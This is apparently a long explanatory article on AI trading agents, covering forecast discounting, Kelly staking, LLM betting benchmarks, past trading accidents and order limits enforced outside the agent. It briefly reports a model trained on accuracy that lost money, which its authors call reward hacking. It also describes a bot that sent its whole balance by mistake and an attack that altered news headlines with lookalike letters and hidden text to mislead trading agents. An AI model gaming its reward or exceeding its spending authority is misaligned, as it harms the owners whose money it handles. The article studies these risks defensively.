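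Some evidence also supports combining forecasts with judgement. In *Active Machine-Learning-Based Trading and Mutual Fund Performance*, Hu, Rohrer and Zhang (2026) trained a neural network to predict US share returns from company data, filings and news. They then checked which mutual funds had chosen the shares with high predicted returns. Between 2002 and 2022, the tenth of funds whose choices most closely matched the predictions beat the tenth whose choices matched least by 2.4% to 3.0% a year after adjusting for risk.

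Hu and colleagues give the credit to managers who combined machine learning with their own expertise. The funds whose holdings agreed most with the network's signals traded relatively little, although following those signals would have required constant trading, so the managers may have been filtering out trades that weren't worth the cost. But Hu and colleagues inferred the use of machine learning from the funds' holdings, and a manager could have chosen the same shares for other reasons. The network is also closer to a rule than to a chatbot's opinion, since it applies the same trained formula to every company. It did more than twice as well as simpler linear versions, which is a good reason not to assume the simplest rule is always best.

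### How large a forecast has to be

The customer can compare a forecast with the alternative of doing nothing by using the agent's own record. Let k be the share of its past claimed edges that materialised:

k = average edge realised before costs / average edge claimed

The agent should then act only if

k × claimed edge > trading costs

Suppose the agent has made 200 one-month forecasts about the shares of small companies. On average, it forecast that they would beat the market by 4 percentage points, and they beat it by 1 point, so k is 0.25. If buying and selling such a share costs 2 points in total, the threshold is 2 / 0.25 = 8 points. When the agent forecasts an edge of 6 points, the expected edge is only about 1.5, so the trade would lose about half a point on average after costs. When it forecasts 10 points, the expected edge is about 2.5, which leaves a profit of about half a point.

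Halden's shares cost less to trade, at 20 basis points, but the agent also claimed a smaller edge, of 80. With k at 0.25, the expected gain before costs is 20 basis points, which only covers the costs, so the agent should skip the trade, as it did after blending its forecast with the price. Both methods discount the agent's claim for past errors, so the software should use only one of them, unless it calculates k from forecasts it has already blended.

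An agent without skill has a k of about zero, so no edge it claims is large enough to justify acting on its forecast. The agents in rta-bench-1 would have a k close to zero whatever edge they had claimed, because their buys and sells trailed the S&P 500 fund by an average of 0.10% over five days, which is indistinguishable from zero.

k is hard to measure. If the monthly returns of those small companies typically differ from the market's by 8 points in either direction, the average over 200 independent forecasts has a standard error of 8 / √200, or about 0.57 points. Dividing by the average claim of 4 points gives a standard error of 0.14 for k. So k could plausibly be anywhere from just below zero to 0.53, which means the right threshold could be under 4 points, or the agent might be better off not trading at all. A cautious customer would use a value below 0.25 until the agent has a longer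 record.

Using a single k can also give too much weight to the largest claims. If the agent's errors and the true edges both followed normal distributions centred on zero, the right k would be the same for claims of every size. But agents sometimes misread millions as billions or use yesterday's price, and blunders like these tend to produce very large claims. Real edges of that size are rare because other traders compete for them.

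For example, suppose that 10 of every 100 claims of 4 points are blunders worth nothing, and the other 90 deliver 30% of what the agent claimed. Then k is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. If blunders make up 70 of every 100 claims of 12 points, k for those claims is only 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and a 12-point claim is worth about 1.1 points. The trade would lose money after costs of 2 points, but with a k of 0.25 it would appear to be worth 3 points and be approved. Portfolio optimisers have a similar weakness because they put the most money into the assets whose estimated returns are most inflated.

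The customer should therefore calculate k separately for small and large claims once she has enough of each. Until then, she could have the software hold back any claim far above the agent's usual range, even though it passes the threshold easily.

Rules should face the same test, because the profit in a rule's backtest is also a claimed edge. If trend following earned 4 points per trade in a backtest but only 1 point afterwards, its k is also 0.25. But the rule's owner can add to the same record for decades, which the customer can't do if the vendor keeps replacing her agent's model.

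## How much to stake on an uncertain forecast

A forecast that passes the test for trading still needs a position size. Agents usually overestimate their edge, so staking more when the estimated edge is larger can lead to stakes that are far too large. An account can then shrink over the long run even if every bet has a real edge.

### The Kelly fraction

In 1956, John Kelly of Bell Labs worked out what share of their capital gamblers should bet to make it grow as fast as possible in the long run. Suppose a contract costs q and pays $1 if an event with probability p happens. If the customer stakes a fraction f of her capital on it, each dollar she owns becomes 1 + f(1 − q)/q when the event happens and 1 − f when it doesn't.

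Each bet multiplies what the previous bets left, so long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of these two factors:

G(f) = p × ln(1 + f(1 − q)/q) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f)

G is highest where its slope is zero, which means

p(1 − q) / (q + f(1 − q)) = (1 − p) / (1 − f)

Solving for f gives the Kelly fraction:

f = (p − q) / (1 − q)

Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, also give the formula for the other side of the bet. If the customer's probability p is below the price q, she should buy "no" and stake (q − p)/q. If the two are equal, she should stake nothing.

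### A real edge and a shrinking account

Suppose a contract costs 50 cents, the agent gives the event a 70% chance, and the true chance is 55%. The agent is right that the contract is cheap, but it claims an edge of 20 points when the real one is 5. Full Kelly stakes (0.70 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 40% of the account. At this price a winning bet earns as much as the stake, so a win multiplies the account by 1.4 and a loss multiplies it by 0.6. The average log growth per bet is

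0.55 × ln(1.4) + 0.45 × ln(0.6) = 0.1851 − 0.2299 = −0.0448

Since e^−0.0448 is 0.956, the account shrinks by about 4.4% per bet. Quarter Kelly stakes 10% instead:

0.55 × ln(1.1) + 0.45 × ln(0.9) = 0.0524 − 0.0474 = +0.0050

Quarter Kelly grows the account by about 0.5% per bet. After 100 bets, 55 of them winners, $10,000 becomes about $16,500 with quarter Kelly and $113 with full Kelly.

The 40% stake still has an expected profit of 4% of the account per bet. If thousands of customers bet this way, most would lose nearly everything, but a few very lucky ones would make enough to raise the group's average wealth.

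The next table shows the long-run growth per bet if the agent says 70% and the true chance is 70%, 55% or 50%.

| Stake | True chance 70% | True chance 55% | True chance 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Kelly (40%) | +8.6% | −4.4% | −8.3% |
| Half Kelly (20%) | +6.3% | 0.0% | −2.0% |
| Quarter Kelly (10%) | +3.6% | +0.5% | −0.5% |

Quarter Kelly does well in the middle column partly because the agent in this example overstated its edge fourfold, so a quarter of its Kelly stake is exactly the right stake for the true 55%. In the last column there is no edge, so no fraction helps.

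*Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) gives an approximation for even-odds bets with small edges. If the true chance of winning is 0.5 + δ, the best stake is 2δ of capital and the growth rate is 2δ². By the same approximation, growth is zero at twice the best stake and negative above that. An agent betting full Kelly therefore loses money in the long run if it estimates its edge at more than twice the true value. The threshold rises to four times the true edge at half Kelly and eight times at quarter Kelly.

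A formula in *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) implies that, before costs, a full-Kelly account grows only if its forecasts are closer to the truth than the market price, as measured by a logarithmic score. This requirement is demanding, and most of ForecastBench's entries failed a similar test against market prices.

Trading costs make the right stake smaller still. If a 50-cent contract has a true 55% chance of paying out, staking 10% of capital gives growth of 0.5% per bet before fees. The 1.75-cent fee that Arora and Malpani applied to 50-cent contracts would cut that growth to about 0.16%.

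### Allowing for error in the forecast

Quarter Kelly is an example of fractional Kelly, which multiplies the Kelly stake by a fixed number below 1. Gamblers have used fractional Kelly for decades. Grady and colleagues describe how Bill Benter, who built a computer system for betting on Hong Kong horse races, used it because his estimates contained errors. He also had to limit his stakes because large bets moved the odds against him.

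If the forecasts are accurate, this caution reduces growth. By the small-edge approximation, half Kelly gives up a quarter of the maximum growth and quarter Kelly gives up a little over half. Many people would still choose to bet less because it makes large losses less likely. With accurate probabilities and many small bets, a full-Kelly account has about a 50% chance of falling to half its starting value at some point. The chance is about 12% with half Kelly and under 1% with quarter Kelly.

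Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that blending the forecast with the market price before calculating the stake has exactly the same effect as fractional Kelly. If the agent's 70% gets a weight of 0.25 and the 50-cent price a weight of 0.75, the blended forecast is 55%, and full Kelly on 55% stakes 10%. If the customer's software already does this, taking a quarter of the Kelly stake discounts the forecast twice for the same error. In this example, the stake would drop to 2.5% and growth to about 0.2% per bet, which is safer but gives up more than half of the available growth.

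The two methods differ once there are trading costs. The software skipped the Halden trade because the blended forecast of 52% was below the break-even point. If it had instead applied fractional Kelly to the agent's original 60%, it would still have bought some shares. Blending first and then subtracting costs is therefore better.

Researchers and bettors disagree about whether uncertainty alone justifies a smaller stake. Baker and McHale's *Optimal Betting Under Parameter Uncertainty* (2013) found that shrinking Kelly stakes to allow for errors in the estimated probability improved results, both in simulations and on tennis bets. The discussion of *Never Go Full Kelly*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes a Bayesian objection that the expected log growth of a single bet depends only on the average of all the probabilities the bettor considers possible. If the bettor's estimate is already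 that average, full Kelly is right. But an agent's stated probability usually isn't. If its 70% forecasts come true 55% of the time, the best estimate is 55%, and both sides would recommend staking about 10% at even odds.

### Scaling by volatility

Kelly stakes can be alarming for shares. After costs, the Halden trade gains about 3.8% at the upper exit and loses about 4.2% at the lower one. For a bet that loses only part of the stake, the Kelly fraction is p divided by the loss, minus (1 − p) divided by the gain. With the agent's original 60%, that is

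0.6/0.042 − 0.4/0.038 ≈ 3.8

The customer would have to buy about $38,000 of Halden shares with a $10,000 account. Even quarter Kelly would put almost her whole account into one company. The formula assumes she can always sell at $48, but if bad news came overnight and the shares opened 30% lower, the full-Kelly position would lose more than the account holds.

Volatility scaling avoids using the agent's probability at all:

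share of account = target volatility / volatility of the asset

If she wants the position to add no more than 5% a year to the account's volatility, and Halden's own volatility is 25%, she can put up to 20% of the account into it, which is the $2,000 position from the original example. If Halden's volatility doubles, the limit falls to $1,000. Ordinary software should make this adjustment rather than the agent, since agents often fail to reduce leverage when markets become more volatile.

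Recent prices are a much better guide to volatility than to future returns, and an overconfident forecast can't enlarge the position. But volatility scaling gives the agent's best idea the same risk as its worst, which is wasteful if the agent can tell them apart. Suppose half of its trades have a Sharpe ratio of 1 and the other half 0, and it knows which are which. Spreading risk equally over all of them would achieve at most half the long-run growth of betting only on the good ones. The method also reacts late to a crisis, because positions are largest after a calm period.

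### The same forecasts with different stakes

In July 2026, *Beyond Forecasting* tested several staking rules on the same set of forecasts. The researchers replayed archived decisions from their trading agent, Raven-Agent, which had been live on Polymarket, and kept the forecasts and prices unchanged.

| Policy | Trades | Return on money staked | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 on every claimed edge | 58 | −10.7% | −24.7% to +3.2% |
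| Stakes proportional to claimed edge | 58 | −55.5% | −71.8% to −29.2% |
| $10 if the claimed edge exceeds 5 points | 48 | −9.3% | −25.1% to +6.8% |
| $10 on trades that pass Raven-Agent's filters | 42 | −4.7% | −20.6% to +11.5% |
| Quarter Kelly on those same trades | 42 | +15.9% | +3.8% to +30.0% |

The first two policies staked $580 each, so the extra loss came entirely from putting more money on the trades with the largest claimed edges. Raven-Agent's filters removed 16 trades because of stale prices, low confidence, thin markets or too much exposure to one event. Those trades had lost about a quarter of the money staked on them.

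The replay didn't compare quarter Kelly with full Kelly, so the last row doesn't show that quarter Kelly is better. Dividing every stake by four doesn't change the return per dollar staked, apart from the effect of any caps. Kelly stakes also increase with the claimed edge, just as the worst policy's stakes do. The profit must therefore have come from the filters, the caps and the way Kelly divides money between cheap and expensive contracts. No policy used Kelly without the filters, or edge-proportional stakes with them, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

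The sample is also very small. The intervals come from resampling individual trades as if they were independent, although the agent often considered several contracts on the same subject, such as the price of oil. Some positions hadn't settled and were valued at market prices. The forecasts were poor, with a Brier score of 0.329 overall and 0.258 on the trades that passed the filters, both worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. A profit from such forecasts could easily be luck. Adding 90 trades from an earlier deployment gave a return of 5.9% with flat stakes, with an interval from −4.5% to +16.1%.

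One of the archived trades shows how large even a quarter-Kelly stake can be. In March 2026, the market price implied a chance of about 65% that crude oil would reach $100 by the end of the month, while Raven-Agent's forecast was 18%. The full Kelly stake would have been 72.5% of the account on "no", and the agent proposed a quarter of that, 18.1%. Part of its evidence was a note that mentioned oil only at "70+". If that note was out of date, the error made the proposed stake larger.

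A much larger simulation had better results with stakes proportional to the claimed edge. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, prove that, before costs, such stakes have a positive expected profit whenever the forecast has a better expected Brier score than the price. For a yes-or-no contract with a true chance of t, a customer who buys 2(p − q) contracts expects to make

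2(p − q)(t − q) = (q − t)² − (p − t)² + (p − q)²

The first two terms on the right are the forecast's accuracy advantage over the price, and the last is its disagreement with the price. In the 70% example, the accuracy advantage is −0.02 and the disagreement is +0.04, so the bet has a positive expected profit even though the forecast is less accurate than the price. But the theorem covers expected profit, not growth, so a customer who stakes 40% of her account each time could still see it shrink.

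Gu and colleagues tested the rule on 94,453 forecasts from 18 combinations of model and prompt. The five combinations with better Brier scores than the market earned 26% to 39% on the money staked when stakes were proportional to the claimed edge, against roughly 2% to 9% when stakes were equal. The other 13 earned between −7% and +17% with proportional stakes, and only one of them did measurably better than with equal stakes. So staking more on larger claimed edges seems to raise returns when the forecasts are better than the market's, which Raven-Agent's probably weren't.

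The simulation assumed that orders don't move prices, and one of the researchers works for Kalshi's research arm. Its full-Kelly accounts often lost everything, but this wasn't a fair test because the published formula divides by 1 − q, where q is the price of a "yes" contract, even for bets on "no". If a "yes" contract costs 90 cents and the agent puts the probability of "yes" at 80%, the formula stakes the whole account on "no", while the correct Kelly stake is 11%.

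Gu and colleagues also ran Gemini 3 on Kalshi for 26 days with $200 of real money, and it finished with $360.67, an 80% return. This is encouraging, but much of the profit came from a few trades, and the return falls to 24% without the three best and three worst. Orders this small are also far easier to fill than those of a large account.

### Being right about the wrong thing

Calculating a Kelly or edge-proportional stake requires knowing how much a correct forecast pays. A prediction-market contract has a fixed payout, but a share or a coin can rise by 0.1% or 10%. In *The Losing Winner*, Jang, Kim and Zhang (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to predict whether the next day's bitcoin market would be rising, falling or roughly flat. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned 0, regardless of how far the price moved.

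*Beyond Forecasting* reports that training made a small model's predictions more accurate but lowered its returns in simulated trading. The most accurate version lost 14.8%. Jang and colleagues call this reward hacking, although the model learned the task they had set. An agent can be right 90% of the time and still lose money if it gains 0.5% on each of nine days and loses 6% on the tenth. The study covers only one model and one asset, so it doesn't show how often higher accuracy comes with lower returns.

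Training on outcomes can also help. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a model with 14 billion parameters roughly matched the accuracy of much stronger models on prediction-market questions and was better calibrated. Its bets returned an estimated 10% or more in a Polymarket simulation. The result probably differs partly because a contract's payout depends only on whether the event happens, so better probabilities translate more directly into better bets.

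### Calculating the stake outside the model

Agents often can produce the Kelly formula but fail to use it. Grady and colleagues gave five models a simulated bankroll and had each bet on the 2023–24 English Premier League season in five separate runs. Nine of the 25 runs used no principled method to choose stakes. In seven, the model wrote code to calculate Kelly stakes but never ran it when placing bets. Six runs lost their entire bankroll.

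Better staking could have kept more of these runs solvent, but it wouldn't have made most of them profitable, because the models' forecasts were worse than the bookmakers' odds, which also included a margin of about 5%. Claude Opus 4.6 consistently used fractional Kelly and never went bankrupt, although it lost 11% on average. In one run, GPT-5.4 concluded it had no edge and placed penny bets for the rest of the season, which was probably the best decision available.

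Some agents also base their stakes on their confidence when they should use their edge. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) calls Grok's staking Kelly-like because its stakes had a correlation of 0.85 with its confidence. But Kelly staking depends on the edge, and the correlation between Grok's stakes and its claimed edge was only 0.13. Gemini staked an average of $84 of its $100 budget and had the most volatile bankroll of the four agents.

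Models can get even the arithmetic wrong. In three runs described in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), they exceeded their betting budget by about 0.2%. That is harmless with play money, but a broker could reject the order. Kimi K2.5 made a far worse mistake in *KellyBench*. It wrote a correct function for quarter-Kelly stakes but repeatedly misformatted its commands and never used the function. It ended the run by accidentally betting 98% of its remaining money on a match between Burnley and Luton.

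## What went wrong in past trading accidents

Kimi lost only simulated money on Burnley and Luton, but trading systems have lost far more in real markets. Some of these losses began with a bad forecast. Others came from the size of the position, the rule for selling it or the software that sent the orders, even though the forecast was reasonable or nobody had made one. A better model would mainly have helped with the first kind.

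### Forecasts that were too high

In 2018, the US property website Zillow began buying homes, renovating them and reselling them. The business, Zillow Offers, made money only if Zillow could forecast what each home would sell for after renovation. An algorithm and a team of pricing analysts set the offers.

In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). On 2 November, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it was closing Zillow Offers, its home-buying business. It had paid more for homes than it now expected to sell them for, and it wrote down their value by about $304 million, or roughly $31,000 for every home bought in the quarter. That was 8% of the average price of the homes it sold. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had yet to buy. For 2021, Zillow Group reported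 a pre-tax loss of $881 million in the division that included Zillow Offers.

The chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the unpredictability of house prices. Investors suing the company also blame its managers, according to court rulings that Zillow Group (2026) attached to a petition to the US Supreme Court. They allege that Zillow had fallen behind its competitors and started Project Ketchup, a programme in which managers raised the algorithm's offers by up to 7%. Purchases more than doubled in one quarter. Zillow also allegedly cut contractors' pay and the amount of work it gave them, so many turned jobs down and unsold homes piled up. A judge has set the trial for September 2027, according to Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*, so no court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

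If Zillow's managers did increase its offers by up to 7%, they deserve much of the blame, since that could explain most of an 8% overpayment. But the algorithm probably had problems too. Zillow said when it closed the business that the algorithm's errors had varied far more than the company expected.

Even an algorithm that was right on average would have led Zillow to overpay for the homes it bought, because owners are more likely to accept an offer that is too high than one that is too low. Trading agents have a similar problem with the contracts they choose to buy.

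A smaller dispute involved Tyndaris, an investment firm that managed money for the Hong Kong investor Samathur Li Kin-kan. It traded with an AI system called K1, which read news and social media to forecast US stock futures. In February 2018 the account lost more than $20 million in one day, when a stop order triggered a sale. Li's company accused Tyndaris of exaggerating what K1 could do. Tyndaris denied this and sued for unpaid fees. The case never went to trial, so it isn't clear whether K1's forecasts were bad, the stop order was badly placed or the client had expected too much.

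### A rule that ignored the price

On 6 May 2010, the US fund manager Waddell & Reed set an algorithm to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 index, to protect its portfolio against a falling market. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The algorithm sold at a target rate of 9% of all trading in the contract, whatever the price.

A rule like this can speed up selling at the worst moment. Suppose other traders exchange 100,000 contracts in ten minutes. To reach 9% of the total, the algorithm sells about 9,900. If prices then fall and frightened traders exchange twice as many contracts in the next ten minutes, the algorithm sells about 19,800, even though there may be fewer willing buyers.

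The sale began at 14:32 New York time. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) reports that the E-mini lost nearly 5% in the three and a half minutes before 14:45:28, when the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. Prices started to rebound almost immediately and were back at their earlier level by 14:55. Some individual shares moved far more. Within about four minutes, Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent and returned to $39.51. Apple briefly traded at almost $100,000 a share.

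The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) investigated. In findings published with the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, they blamed the combination of the large automated sale and an already unsettled market.

CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where the E-mini trades, disputed the seller's role. It calculated that the seller accounted for less than 5% of sales during the steepest part of the fall and sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising. CME had an interest in defending its market, but these numbers make it hard to blame the algorithm alone.

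Kyle and Obizhaeva used data on about 400,000 orders in US shares to estimate how far a sale of a given size should move prices (*Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, 2023). Their formula predicts a fall of 0.61% for the 2010 sale, but prices fell 5.12%. They suggest that the speed of the selling may have made the temporary fall larger.

Aldrich and colleagues examined every order in the E-mini market, including those that never led to a trade, and found the official explanation consistent with the data. They doubted the US government's later claim that Navinder Sarao, a London trader, had helped cause the crash by spoofing (placing orders he meant to cancel). Orders as far from the market price as his had almost no relation to later price movements. They also found that reports of trades in a large S&P 500 fund arrived up to 90 seconds late, but they couldn't tell whether the delays helped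 cause the crash or resulted from it.

Two other papers, both titled *The Flash Crash*, look at the traders who might have stopped the fall. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found that high-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, kept to their usual trading pattern as prices dropped. Menkveld and Yueshen suggest that trading that normally keeps prices in line between markets had broken down.

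The algorithm was therefore probably one cause among several. Its design was still poor, because it had no instruction to slow down or stop when the price collapsed. A person selling by hand would probably have noticed that something was wrong, and a simple price limit would probably have halted the sales.

### Software that sent the wrong orders

The 2012 accident at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, involved no forecast. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings, describes the sequence of events.

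| Date or time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2003 | Knight stops using a function called Power Peg, which split large orders into small ones, but leaves the code on its servers |
| 2005 | Knight moves the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and doesn't retest the function |
| From 27 July 2012 | A technician installs new code on seven of eight servers and misses the eighth, and nobody checks |
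| 1 August, from about 8:01 | An internal system sends staff 97 e-mails mentioning "Power Peg disabled" before the market opens, but nobody acts on them |
| 1 August, after the 9:30 opening | Power Peg starts on the eighth server and keeps sending orders, because it can't tell that they are complete |
| Within the next 45 minutes | Staff remove the new code from the seven working servers, which starts Power Peg on those too |

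The new code reused an on-off setting that had once activated Power Peg, so the setting started Power Peg again on the eighth server. From 212 customer orders, Knight's system made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold short. Knight lost more than $460 million getting rid of these positions, or about $170,000 for each second of the accident.

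Knight had a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but no software enforced it. Senior staff could see the position growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen didn't show the limits or send alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had no written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, and its technicians tried to find the fault while the orders kept going out.

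The SEC concluded that a second person checking the installation could have prevented the accident. Knight also had a warning ten months earlier, when one of its trading desks used test data to quote prices in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that desk's system but didn't look for similar weaknesses elsewhere. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million, which was small compared with what Knight had already lost.

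An AI agent can make this sort of mistake without any old code. Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026) describes Lobstar Wilde, a crypto trading bot that an OpenAI employee set up in February 2026 with $50,000. Within three days of going live, it tried to send a small tip to a stranger on X and instead sent everything it held, which the bot valued at about $250,000.

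The owner had told the bot to "make no mistakes". That instruction can't stop a mistaken transfer, but a $100 limit in the payment software would have blocked this one. People also enter wrong amounts, as a Citigroup trader did on a far larger scale in 2022. Finder sees the accident as a case of software misreading plain language and acting before anyone could step in. The bot wasn't connected to a brokerage account, and the error was in a payment rather than a trade, so the accident isn't evidence about how well agents forecast.

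### Too many traders in the same position

A trade that is sensible for one fund can become dangerous when many funds hold it. Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a US hedge fund, bet that price gaps between similar bonds would narrow. The gaps were small, so the fund borrowed heavily to make the bets worthwhile. At the start of 1998 it had roughly $25 of assets for every dollar of its own money, so a 4% fall in those assets would wipe out that money.

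In August 1998 Russia defaulted on its debt. Frightened investors bought the safest bonds and sold the rest, which widened the price gaps between them. Other funds and banks held many of the same positions as LTCM and were selling them too, which widened the gaps further. LTCM lost about $4.6 billion in less than four months. In September the Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought together 14 firms, which put in about $3.6 billion to prevent a sudden collapse. They later wound the fund down and got their money back.

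Funds run by statistical models had a similar shock in August 2007. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied it by simulating a common strategy that buys shares that have just fallen and sells short those that have just risen. Without the leverage that real funds used, the strategy lost about 6.9% over three days from 7 August, then regained 5.9% on the fourth day. A fund that closed its positions on the third day would have taken the loss and missed the rebound.

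Khandani and Lo think that at least one large fund sold quickly in August 2007, perhaps to raise cash, and that its sales moved prices against every fund with similar holdings. The sharp reversal in prices fits this explanation, but Khandani and Lo inferred it from prices without seeing the funds' trades. Kyle and Obizhaeva left LTCM and August 2007 out of their study because nobody has published how much the funds sold.

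In the years before the October 1987 crash, many large investors adopted portfolio insurance, a rule that sells stock index futures as the market falls in order to limit losses. The rule works reasonably well for a single investor, but when many investors follow it, each fall triggers sales that can cause the next fall.

US stock prices fell by 32% in the 1987 crash, and portfolio insurance could have caused about half of that fall. By Kyle and Obizhaeva's formula, the insurers' sales over the crash should have lowered prices by about 17%. The formula is rough, since it predicts a fall of 46% for the 1929 crash, when prices actually fell by 25%. Many economists thought portfolio insurance was too small to matter because its sales on the worst day of the 1987 crash came to only 0.2% of the market's value.

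The same thing could happen to the Halden trade. Suppose 10,000 customers use the same model and each buys $2,000 of shares, for a total of $20 million. If all their stop orders are at $48, the first sales can push the price down before the others go through. A customer whose 40 shares sell at $46 loses about $160, nearly twice the $84 she had planned for. She could not see this risk by looking at her own account.

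### Whether AI agents will move together

Traders can move together because they copy each other, which economists call herding. In 2025, the Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee used a classic laboratory experiment to test whether language models herd. Each trader received some private information about an asset and could see what earlier traders had done. The models herded less than people had, relying more on their own information. They did herd when the instructions steered them towards maximising profit in situations where following others was the best choice.

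This is encouraging, but it covers only one way that agents could end up with the same trade. The funds in August 2007 had built similar strategies from similar data, so they could make the same trades without copying each other's orders. Two agents that run on the same model and read the same news can likewise reach the same decision, even if neither has any information about the other.

Signs of this already appear in the correlated errors that Li, Li and Cong found, and in the way most of *LiveTradeBench*'s models changed sides together on the ceasefire contract. Customers may also have few models to choose from, since Robinhood's simpler version offers models from only two companies. Shared news sources add another risk, because many agents could read the same altered headline and make the same bad trade at once. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which altering headlines on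 a single day, using lookalike letters and hidden text, cut annual trading returns by an average of 3.67 percentage points.

Simulated markets give a first idea of what many agents might do to prices. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) had language models trade an asset whose true value was always 14. Each trader could work this out from the rules, because the asset paid an average dividend of 0.7 per round and cash earned 5% interest (0.7/0.05 = 14). Groups of people playing the same game are known to produce bubbles, in which the price rises far above the true value and then crashes.

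The researchers ran markets of 20 copies of a single model and compared them with 19 markets of people. The average price in the human markets was typically about 21 units from the true value. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet the gap was 0.7, and even with GPT-3.5, the worst of the six models, it was about 5. Copies of a model also varied less in their strategies than people did. That did no harm here, because the better models estimated the value correctly. In a real market nobody can calculate Halden's true value so easily, and if 20 copies all overestimate it, none of them will sell.

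Henning and colleagues also put all six models into the same market, with four copies of each. They ran this three times. The price stayed near 14 twice and formed a bubble once.

A study of newer models found bubbles more often. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 models in a market where six agents only had to forecast the price. The forecasts then determined it:

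price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

If all six agents forecast 60, the price is (60 + 3)/1.05 = 60, where 3 is the average dividend and 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5%. This is also the asset's true value. If they all forecast 100, the price is about 98, so their forecast is nearly correct even though it is far above the true value. The agents earned more for more accurate forecasts, and nothing if they missed by more than 7. While the price is 98, an agent that forecasts the true value of 60 therefore earns nothing.

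With some models, the price settled at the true value, while others produced bubbles, which the researchers defined as at least three rounds in a row with a price above 300. When they mixed the models, the same set-up could produce a stable price in one run and repeated bubbles in another. Bubbles sometimes formed even when only a minority of the agents were prone to them. Using more advanced models didn't reliably prevent bubbles. These models began following trends when they traded among agents that did, and Gemini 3 Flash earned more by doing so but made prices more volatile.

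Bubbles form more easily in the experiment than in a real market, because six forecasts set the whole price and nobody can profit by betting against it. Today's agents probably account for too little of the trading in most large stocks to have such an effect. Still, the results show that a market where models trade together can be unstable even if each model behaves well on its own. Real trouble would be most likely in a small company's shares or a thinly traded event contract, where a few hundred similar orders can move the price.

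### Which accidents better forecasts would have prevented

| Accident | What failed | Duration | Loss | Would better price forecasts have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zillow Offers, 2021 | Price forecasts, and possibly managers' changes to them | Months | $881 million before tax in 2021 | Probably, if managers had followed them |
| Tyndaris, 2018 | Disputed | Over $20 million lost in one day | Over $20 million | Unknown |
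| LTCM, 1998 | Borrowing and shared positions | Under four months | About $4.6 billion | Only by predicting the panic |
| Statistical funds, 2007 | Shared positions | Three days, then a rebound | Varied by fund | Only by predicting other funds' sales |
| Portfolio insurance, 1987 | A selling rule that many investors shared | Days | Part of a 32% market fall | No |
| Flash crash, 2010 | Probably a selling rule that ignored price, among other causes | Minutes | A 5% fall in the E-mini, soon reversed | No |
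| Knight Capital, 2012 | Old code and missing controls | 45 minutes | Over $460 million | No |
| Lobstar Wilde, 2026 | Amount of a payment | One transfer | About $250,000 | No |

Zillow's losses are the only ones that better price forecasts would clearly have reduced, and even with the same forecasts, a cap on the number of unsold homes would have made them much smaller. LTCM's forecasts turned out to be largely right, but the fund had borrowed too much to survive until the price gaps it had bet on narrowed. Knight's software would have sent the same orders even with a perfect forecast for all 154 stocks.

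Several of the worst accidents involved rules-based systems. Portfolio insurance, Waddell & Reed's algorithm and Knight's order router all ran as coded, so a customer who replaces her agent's forecasts with a fixed rule still needs limits on what the software can buy and sell. These accidents don't show that rules are more dangerous than forecasts, because AI agents have had much less time and money to cause a famous accident. Software has followed rules in very large accounts for decades, while brokers opened ordinary customers' accounts to AI agents only in 2026.

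## Limits that the agent cannot override

A separate program has to enforce the hard limits, and only that program can send orders to the broker. The agent writes each proposed order in a fixed format, such as "buy 40 Halden at $50.05 or less", and the program checks it against a list of limits. The program described in *Execution Is the New Attack Surface* (2026) can allow an order, shrink it or block it.

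If the agent writes 400 shares instead of 40, the order comes to about $20,000, and a $2,000 cap blocks it however confident the agent is. The cap also blocks an order that large if the cause is a bad forecast or a fake headline. But an order for 40 shares based on a bad forecast still passes, because the program checks only the order.

### What the main limits stop

The table shows how a cautious customer might set up her $10,000 account.

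| Limit | Example | What it stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order size | No order above $2,000 | 400 shares instead of 40 | Many smaller orders |
| Total exposure | At most $2,000 in one company and $8,000 overall | Small orders that add up | Several companies falling together |
| Leverage | No borrowing | A 4% fall that costs 8% of her money | Losing most of the account without borrowing |
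| Price band | No order more than 5% from the last price | Offering $500 instead of $50 | A bad trade at the market price |
| Loss-based halt | No new positions once the account is 10% below its highest value | Trading on through a losing streak | Further losses on existing positions |
| Permitted instruments | Only the shares of 50 large companies | Options and obscure coins | Bad choices among the 50 |
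| Stop switch | One button that cancels waiting orders and blocks new ones | A fault that someone has noticed | Everything before she presses it |

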